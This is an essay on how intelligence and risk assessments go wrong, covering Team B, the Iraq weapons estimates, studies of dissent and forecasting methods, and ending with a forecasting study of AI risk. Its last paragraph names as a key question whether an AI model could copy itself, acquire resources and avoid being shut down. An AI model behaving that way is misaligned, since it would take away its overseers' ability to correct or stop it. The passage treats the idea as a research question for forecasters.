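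Team B's strangest argument was about Soviet efforts to detect American submarines. The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which navies detect mainly by sound. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on other ways of finding them, but the official estimate gave it little chance of success within ten years. Team B replied that, after so much investment, the absence of a working system was "difficult to understand" and could mean that the Soviets had already deployed one.

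The investment was a reason to take the possibility seriously. The failure to find a system was not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment alone suggests a 20% chance that a system exists, and that American intelligence would notice a real one half the time. If it notices nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

P(system exists | nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11%

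If the system were impossible to detect, the chance would stay at 20%. Finding nothing could raise it only if analysts were more likely to report a system when none existed than when one did.

Part of Team B's complaint was reasonable. The team insisted that the probability of Soviet success was not zero and asked for a fuller review of the evidence. But the official forecast was right. In 1993 Congress's auditors told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that no existing or foreseeable technology could reliably locate even one submerged American missile submarine.

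### The technical panels

The panels on air defence and missile accuracy went much better than the one on Soviet objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between these two panels and the agencies' analysts, and concluded that both panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. The discussions of Soviet objectives produced little give-and-take on the broader issues.

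The subject probably explains much of the difference. Two engineers who disagree about a missile's accuracy can often name a measurement that would change their minds, but it is much harder to name one that would settle whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. Pipes notes that the CIA had little trouble staffing the technical panels, because their tasks required less political judgement.

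But a good discussion didn't guarantee a correct answer. Pipes's panel cited the accuracy panel's report when it complained that the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress. The agencies halved their estimate of the accuracy of the most dangerous Soviet ICBMs in the mid-1980s, according to an article by the historian John Prados in the same Senate volume as Cahn's. That undid much of the case for a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could supposedly destroy America's land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* adds that even if the Soviets had been able to do this, it probably could not have brought them political gains, because any attack would have been so uncertain.

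### Was Team B useful?

Team B's defenders think its critics ignored the main question, which was whether the panel was right. Pipes complained that journalists and politicians asked about the panel's motives and almost never about whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop made a similar objection to the Senate committee's report, which deliberately avoided judging whose estimates were correct. Wallop thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was true.

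Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, since the aim was to find out why those estimates had been too low. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited sceptics of the missile gap.

Even some of Team B's critics accepted its point about mirror-imaging. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a critique in the CIA's files, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agrees that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The Senate committee likewise found the official discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful. In its introduction to excerpts from Team B's report (*From the Archives*, 2025), the National Institute for Public Policy argues that some of the same pitfalls still affect American assessments.

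Critics object to both the process and the conclusions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outside review was legitimate, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Rovner also concludes that Ford's administration politicized intelligence on the Soviet threat. Garthoff, as quoted in the online article *Team B*, judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

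Garthoff's verdict seems slightly too harsh, given what the CIA's critique and the Senate committee conceded. Team B was right that the estimators had untested assumptions about Soviet leaders. But it replaced those with assumptions that, as Prados argues, had no more solid evidence behind them, and these led to its worst forecasts. For example, it assumed that Soviet leaders would spend whatever superiority required, which made 500 bombers a natural guess.

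### The Rumsfeld Commission

Team B's admirers brought the method back in the 1990s. Republicans in Congress thought the CIA was playing down the danger of long-range missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. They secured an outside commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Ford's defence secretary, with Wolfowitz as a member. Representative Floyd Spence, who had worked on its charter, described the commission as a "Team B" approach, according to Mitchell.

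In July 1998 the commission warned that North Korea and Iran could have missiles capable of reaching the United States within about five years. Supporters of missile defence used the warning very effectively. By 2003 neither country had such a missile, and Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, called the predictions "dead wrong".

Thielmann's verdict leaves out that the commission counted its five years from a country's decision to build such a missile. The commission also warned that the United States might not notice that decision. The warning looked prescient in August 1998, when North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, but North Korea didn't test an intercontinental missile until 2017. Counting from the decision also made the forecast very hard to refute, since outsiders couldn't say when the five years had begun.

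### How rival teams go wrong

Mitchell, a scholar of argumentation, compares these exercises with the rules of fair debate. Each side should set out its case and then face the strongest attacks an informed opponent can make. An outside judge whom both sides have accepted should decide only after both cases have been tested this way. Mitchell uses the term "Team B intelligence coup" for cases where participants accept such rules at first and then drop them to gain an advantage. The examples given are Team B, the Rumsfeld Commission and a Pentagon unit that worked on intelligence before the Iraq war.

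Mitchell argues that Team B's members became judges of their own case by leaking their conclusions before the contest had ended. That part of the argument depends on who leaked, which the Senate committee never established. Mitchell also deliberately chose cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often rival teams fail. The two technical panels of 1976 suggest that failure isn't inevitable. The problems with the panel on Soviet objectives point to five faults in its design.

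A team's conclusion is informative only if the team might have reached a different one, so choosing members for their views makes it less informative. Suppose a hawkish panel would conclude that a threat was greater than estimated 95% of the time if it was, and 90% of the time if it was not. A reader who thought a greater threat was 50% likely should move only to 51% on hearing the panel's conclusion. The panel's individual arguments may still be valuable, as Team B's argument about mirror-imaging was, but readers have to judge them one by one.

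**A challenge from one side only.** Moynihan's example of 1962 counts against the design as much as for it. Sceptics of the missile gap would have been useful then because the estimates were too high, but in 1976 nobody could be sure which way the current estimates erred. The government appointed no team to argue that they were too alarming, although some American forecasts of the 1970s did turn out far too high. A team that argues only that a threat is greater than estimated can correct an underestimate, but it will make any existing overestimate worse.

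**The exercise had no agreed test of who was right.** Neither side had to state in advance what evidence would count against its view. A forecast of 500 bombers by 1984 could be checked, but only more than seven years later. The claim that Moscow sought superiority was compatible with almost any observation. Team B treated even the failure to find an anti-submarine system as a possible sign that one was hidden.

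**The exercise had no neutral judge.** The advisory board already thought the estimates were too low when it asked for the exercise, and it then helped choose the challengers and heard the results. Bush could not easily act as judge either, since he was responsible for the official estimate and had also approved the challenge to it. On the submarine question, Team B itself recommended a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality" about the outcome.

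The release was politically timed, with the first leak coming just before an election and the biggest just before a new president took office. The full report stayed secret until 1992, so for sixteen years the public could read its alarming conclusions but not check the reasoning behind them. Secrecy also hurt Team B. Pipes complained that prominent critics dismissed the report without having read it, and the CIA and the board refused his suggestion that they issue a short official statement about the exercise.

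## How did the Iraq weapons assessments go wrong?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no substantial stockpiles and no nuclear programme. The fullest account of the error is the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed. Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led the commission.

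### The earlier underestimate

Twelve years earlier, the same agencies had made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one than almost anyone expected. The agencies had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but Iraq later admitted to making about 30,000.

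Analysts correctly concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding things, which made it hard for any later search to reassure them. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, and admitted that they couldn't tell whether Iraq had started. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a bomb. According to the WMD Commission, they came to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment.

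### Three weeks in September

In May 2002 the White House asked for a paper on Iraq's weapons that it could publish. Between 9 and 17 September, with Congress about to vote on war, four Democratic senators asked for a classified National Intelligence Estimate, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Intelligence officers assembled a draft from existing papers by 23 September and discussed it at a single all-day meeting on the 25th. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October.

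An estimate typically takes three to six months. This one also skipped review by outside experts, who a senior official thought would only have been "an amen chorus". Analysts told the Senate committee's staff that the rush let errors through, but most thought that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. A chapter of the committee's report, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, quotes a CIA analyst who thought the statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess that".

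The table compares the main judgements in the CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the declassified summary of the estimate, with what investigators found after the war.

| Judgement | Confidence | Dissent | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons | High | None | No substantial stockpile |
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | None | Iraq had destroyed its stocks by about 1992 |
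| Iraq is likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007–2009 | Moderate | State Department | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed UN range limits | High | None | Correct |

The Air Force also dissented from a judgement that Iraq was probably building a small drone to spread biological agents. It thought the drone was mainly for reconnaissance.

Three days after approving the estimate, the agencies released a public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version dropped "We judge that". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* lists other omissions, including the State Department's dissent and an admission that the agencies lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. Not all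 the cuts made Iraq look worse, since some removed alarming passages, such as one on possible attacks inside the United States. But removing the admissions of ignorance made the remaining claims look firmer.

The assessments went wrong partly for clerical reasons. The public paper and the classified estimate started as separate projects, and officials left phrases such as "we assess" out of the classified summary when they tried to make the two documents match.

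### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were more likely meant for the bodies of small artillery rockets.

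The Energy specialists argued that the tubes were too narrow for centrifuges and their walls too thick. An Energy laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but badly. A centrifuge Iraq had built before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment work. With these tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and no country seeking its first bomb had ever run that many. The tubes also had the same dimensions and alloy as rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

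The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design, and that the only centrifuges Iraq had made without much foreign help had thick aluminium rotors. It also thought Iraq's specifications were too precise for rockets. The Department of Energy answered that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign weapon often demand needless precision. The CIA's doubt about the precision was understandable, since even the Iraq Survey Group found it odd that Iraq kept ordering such precise tubes while accepting cruder ones for the same rockets. The group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

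The CIA became more confident when the Army's rocket experts called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But those experts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, which the Energy Department had published a year earlier. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

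Energy's dissent was one bracketed sentence in the estimate's summary. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) had a longer statement at the end of the summary and more in an annex on page 84. INR had no centrifuge laboratory and relied on Energy's technical judgement, but added that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the tube purchases secret. It saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials played down both dissents when they cited the tubes in public.

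The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of Iraq's attempts to buy other equipment and reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. The Niger reports turned out to come from forged documents. An Energy analyst denied any political pressure but told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the other agencies.

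The phrase "most agencies" therefore hid a disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and the Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the aluminium tubes, which the Department of Energy thought had nothing to do with the programme. Counting agencies also gave the government's nuclear specialists no more weight than agencies with much less nuclear expertise.

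### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons depended mostly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He described mobile factories for making germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon agency's officers never tried to establish whether he was reliable. They considered themselves a "conduit" and thought that checking was the analysts' job, but the analysts could confirm only that his story was plausible.

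The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources. Three other people had described mobile facilities, but each had supplied only one report. One had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, and analysts started using it again in July. Another took back his account after the war.

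An invented example shows why the number of independent sources matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the mobile factories exist (odds of 1 to 4), and that each independent report is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to about 87%. If all three come from one person repeating himself, the odds only triple, and the chance is about 43%.

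In 2001, two foreign intelligence services warned that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In the autumn of 2002, a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. But Germany officially stood by his reports, and at a heated CIA meeting in December, the agency's weapons analyst successfully argued for trusting him.

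Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing about these doubts. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly beforehand. McLaughlin does not remember this and says he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known. The WMD Commission did not try to settle who was right, but it found that some officials who knew about Curveball's problems did not know how much depended on him, while others who did know this denied knowing about the problems. The division chief said he had assumed there were other sources.

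The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons site. Managers had earlier resisted a retraction, partly because they worried about how it would look to the agency's leaders and the White House. They also forced out an analyst who had pressed for one.

### The Pentagon's own analysis

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, had a small team reread raw intelligence for links between terrorist groups and governments. Feith's staff came to believe that Iraq was cooperating closely with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. The CIA saw scattered contacts but no working alliance.

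In August 2002 the staff presented their case to George Tenet, the CIA's director, and in September to White House officials. The White House version had an extra slide criticising how the agencies assessed the evidence. The staff also listed a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and the leader of the hijackers as a known contact, although the agencies had not been able to confirm it.

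The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed this work in February 2007 and found it lawful and authorised but "inappropriate". Feith's office had given senior officials alternative intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that the staff were criticising intelligence rather than producing it, and that policy officials ought to criticise it.

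Feith was right that officials may challenge analysts, and the WMD Commission considers such challenges legitimate even when officials make them because they dislike the conclusions. But the briefing at the CIA left out the critical slide, so the White House heard an accusation that Tenet had not had a chance to answer. That removed the main benefit of having two groups look at the same evidence.

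### Five inquiries

Two former senior civil servants, Robin Butler and John Chilcot, each led one of the British inquiries in the table. Both inquiries examined the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002.

| Inquiry | Main question | Finding on political influence |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2004 | How did the agencies reach their judgements? | No evidence that officials pressured analysts to change judgements about weapons |
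| Butler, 2004 | How good was British intelligence? | No deliberate distortion, but the dossier made the evidence seem firmer than it was |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | Why were the agencies wrong? | No judgement changed under pressure, but the climate discouraged doubt |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Did officials' public statements match the intelligence? | Claims about weapons often did but left out disagreements; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not |
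| Chilcot, 2016 | How did Britain go to war? | Blair's office did not improperly influence the text, but its certainty was not justified |

### Were the assessments politicized?

Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, argued in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article that the administration used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made to invade Iraq. Analysts knew which answers the administration would welcome, and Pillar thought this could sway them without anyone giving an order.

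The WMD Commission heard similar testimony and reached a different verdict. The officer in Pillar's post described a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable, but did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence. The commission accepted that this climate made analysts too willing to believe dubious reports. But it found no evidence that anyone had skewed a judgement to please policymakers, so it didn't call this politicization. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as politicization.

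The inquiries' methods also limited what they could find. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used intelligence, and it relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their judgements. Analysts could honestly answer no even if they had checked welcome evidence less carefully than unwelcome evidence. The Senate committee's leaders disagreed about whether pressure had affected the analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, saw no evidence of undue pressure, while the senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, stressed how forcefully the administration had already stated its conclusions in public.

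Rovner argues in the FPRI essay that the intelligence was politicized. His theory is that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they need help selling a controversial policy. American analysts were open about how little they knew until the summer of 2002, when their estimates became much more ominous. They raised their upper estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile from 100 tonnes to 500 without new information, apparently because Iraq had owned about that much before the Gulf War. In Britain, one of Blair's press officers suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the country's senior intelligence body, to make it "more interesting to the media". When inspectors returned to Iraq that winter and found little, neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered their assessments.

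The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) is more cautious, concluding that the change in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. It cites the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence and the Pentagon's separate operation. CIA analysts who took part in the visits told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the vice president mostly listened and asked questions.

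Some of the timing counts against Rovner's explanation. The CIA concluded in 2001, soon after the tubes turned up, that they were for centrifuges. Curveball's reports began in January 2000, under President Bill Clinton, and by October 2001 CIA analysts were already writing that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents. So the two most important mistakes came before the campaign for war. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons.

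Many analysts reported pressure, especially from the Pentagon, to find links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, yet the CIA remained sceptical of an alliance. Analysts reported much less pressure about weapons, but their weapons assessments were badly wrong. If pressure had been the main cause, the larger error should have been about al-Qaeda. The most likely explanation is that analysts already believed Iraq had the weapons but not that it had allied with al-Qaeda.

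The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, thought the agencies' basic conclusion was plausible. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors and was enduring ruinous sanctions rather than cooperating fully, which was hard to explain if it had nothing to hide. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

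Analysts seem to have concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction mostly from the country's history and from weak sources. The political climate was probably part of why they wrote that Iraq had the weapons, rather than that it probably did. Congress might have given the inspectors more time if it had read that Iraq probably had the weapons but that there was little recent evidence.

### Iran in 2007

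Five years after the Iraq estimate, the agencies faced the charge that they had overcorrected. In 2005 they had judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they opened a new estimate by judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared enrichment plant. Most readers missed the footnote. Bush later wrote that he had wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid another Iraq that they had underestimated Iran.

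Michael Rubin, a critic of the agencies, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The intelligence community fails on Iran* (2026) that the reversal came from a change of definition rather than new intelligence, and that analysts wanted to stop Bush from taking a hard line.

The definition did matter, since enriching uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb. But press reports at the time described new intelligence, including communications in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort took place before the end of 2003, though some work continued until 2009. The central judgement therefore looks roughly right. The stronger complaint is that putting the qualification in a footnote made Iran look less dangerous than the full estimate did. The agencies also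 judged that Iran was keeping open the option of building a weapon.

### New analytic standards

Congress responded to the failures over Iraq and the 2001 attacks with a law in December 2004. The law created a director of national intelligence and required a process for alternative analysis, meaning a serious look at explanations other than the favoured one. In June 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis at all the agencies. It requires analysts to be independent of political considerations, describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. A 2015 revision gave terms of probability numerical ranges, so that "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance.

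Several of these rules address specific faults in the Iraq estimate. Describing the sources would have exposed the estimate's dependence on Curveball, and separating evidence from assumptions would have made it hard to write "Baghdad has" as a statement of fact. But the agencies already had formal ways to challenge assumptions in 2002, and the Senate committee found they did not use them. Analysts can also meet a requirement to consider alternatives by adding a token paragraph near the end of a report.

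Some evidence suggests that practice improved. In 2005 the WMD Commission found recent estimates more open about weak sources and disagreements, and by then agencies had to vouch for the reliability of the sources they supplied. The 2007 Iran estimate included a table comparing its judgements with those of 2005.

It is much harder to tell whether the standards make assessments more accurate, partly because most estimates stay secret. Even checking compliance is difficult. In a 2019 experiment, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use the directive's criteria to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual scorers often disagreed, even after training, but averages across several scorers were reliable, so the researchers recommended using at least three scorers for each report.

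## Do rival teams and devil's advocates improve judgement?

When Congress required alternative analysis in 2004, researchers had done little to test whether the available methods made analysts more accurate. One of those methods, the devil's advocate, dates to 1587, when the Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The term now means anyone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is better than no challenge, but worse than someone who really disagrees.

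### Assigned and sincere dissent

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of her experiments in which sincere dissenters and devil's advocates used the same script. In one, people at partitioned computers discussed how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured less than $150,000. They thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the experimenters had written every message in advance. In some groups "person B" argued for a large award, and participants were told either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

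Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote points on both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone playing a part because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate believed the assigned argument and that another disagreed with it, but didn't know what the third thought. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to propose more solutions to a management problem. The advocate who believed the argument did no better than the other two, even though the only difference from the sincere dissenter was that the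 experimenter had asked the advocate to argue the position.

Nemeth's account doesn't give the size of these differences. The experiments also measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer, and a risk assessor who comes up with more ideas can still pick a wrong one.

### Does disagreement lead to better answers?

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested accuracy directly in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by asking 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. One candidate was the best on the full evidence, but in most groups the researchers divided the evidence so that nobody could see this without learning what the others knew. Intelligence agencies that each hold part of the evidence face a similar problem.

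| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Members agree on a wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the evidence | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the evidence instead of 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any evidence.

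The size of this benefit is uncertain. The observed gap between 7% and 26% is 19 percentage points, but with so few groups the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 points. A 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of unanimous ones choosing correctly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment wasn't very successful at creating the disagreement it was meant to study.

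The larger improvement, from 26% to 62%, came from having a group member who was already right. A one-sided panel like Team B can provide that benefit only if the original estimate is wrong in the direction the organisers expect.

Devil's advocates do seem useful when the alternative is no dissent. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, but the case for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that such techniques also give a discussion more structure, which could explain some of the improvement. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes another experiment in which the evidence was divided among team members. Teams with a devil's advocate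 made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but had more ill feeling.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement worked partly by changing how confident people were. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups became less likely to keep putting money into a failing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

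### Testing the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to make a single analyst do some of the work of a rival team. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

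Evidence in favour of an explanation doesn't count, which can give odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has almost no support but only one weak point against it. The method ranks B as more likely.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, were trained in the method and used it. Everyone then estimated how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four invented tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. If each fact counted as separate evidence, the correct answers under Bayes' rule were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

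Analysts who used the method were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for those who didn't. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.43), which could easily be chance in a sample this small. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the method improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that the method makes analysts less accurate either.

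The method did make analysts better at recognising which facts were useful. But *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that only 3 of the 25 trained analysts took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. About a third of each group picked the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the contrary evidence, so the experiment tested the method as people use it after a half-day course.

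Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That seems right for weighing evidence. But the method may still help keep analysts from overlooking an explanation, which is one of its main purposes. The experiment didn't test this, because it gave everyone the four possible explanations in advance.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with the method and 154% without it. Correcting the totals reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Part of the gain came from pulling answers towards the middle, which made random numbers more accurate too. But averaging also improved the analysts'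 ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers.

A RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that no American intelligence agency routinely measured how these techniques affected the quality of its work. In a sample of 29 CIA assessments, 23 showed no sign that the analysts had used any of them.

### Who judges the assessor, and on what

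The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone. In a 1989 experiment with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who knew their audience's political views shifted their stated views towards the audience's. Those who didn't know the audience's views thought about the issues in a more complex way. But people who had already committed to a position mostly looked for ways to defend it. A risk assessor who reports to executives eager to launch a product is like the people who knew their audience's views.

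It also matters whether the audience judges how carefully people reached a conclusion (process accountability) or whether the conclusion was right (outcome accountability). In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock favoured process accountability, because people who expect to be judged on results tend to become defensive and stick with failing decisions.

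A later experiment partly contradicted that advice. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters judged on outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time, but those judged on process were better at sharing what they knew. Unlike most assessors of catastrophic risk, these forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right.

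Tetlock's forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each yes-or-no question, the scorer takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens:

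Brier score = [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.047

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers.)

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe, but overstating a small risk worsens that score much more than understating it. Suppose an assessor correctly believes that an accident has a 5% chance of happening. Reporting 5% gives an expected score of 0.0475, where lower is better. Reporting 20% raises it to 0.07, while reporting 1% raises it only to 0.0491.

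The deflating assessor's penalty is so small that it would take a very long record to detect. The inflating assessor's expected penalty would reach twice the typical random variation in the comparison after about 34 independent forecasts of this kind, and the deflating assessor's would reach it after about 475. Nobody will have a record of 475 possible AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to score themselves on smaller, more frequent events and hope that skill at those carries over.

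### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence might settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried this with AI risk after a 2022 tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament involved 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups disagreed widely about AI.

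*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, describes a collaboration that took place in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe by 2100.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
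|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After weeks of reading and argument, the groups' estimates still differed by more than a hundredfold. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to opposing arguments couldn't explain the disagreement, since the project had supplied plenty of both.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to a leading crux to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

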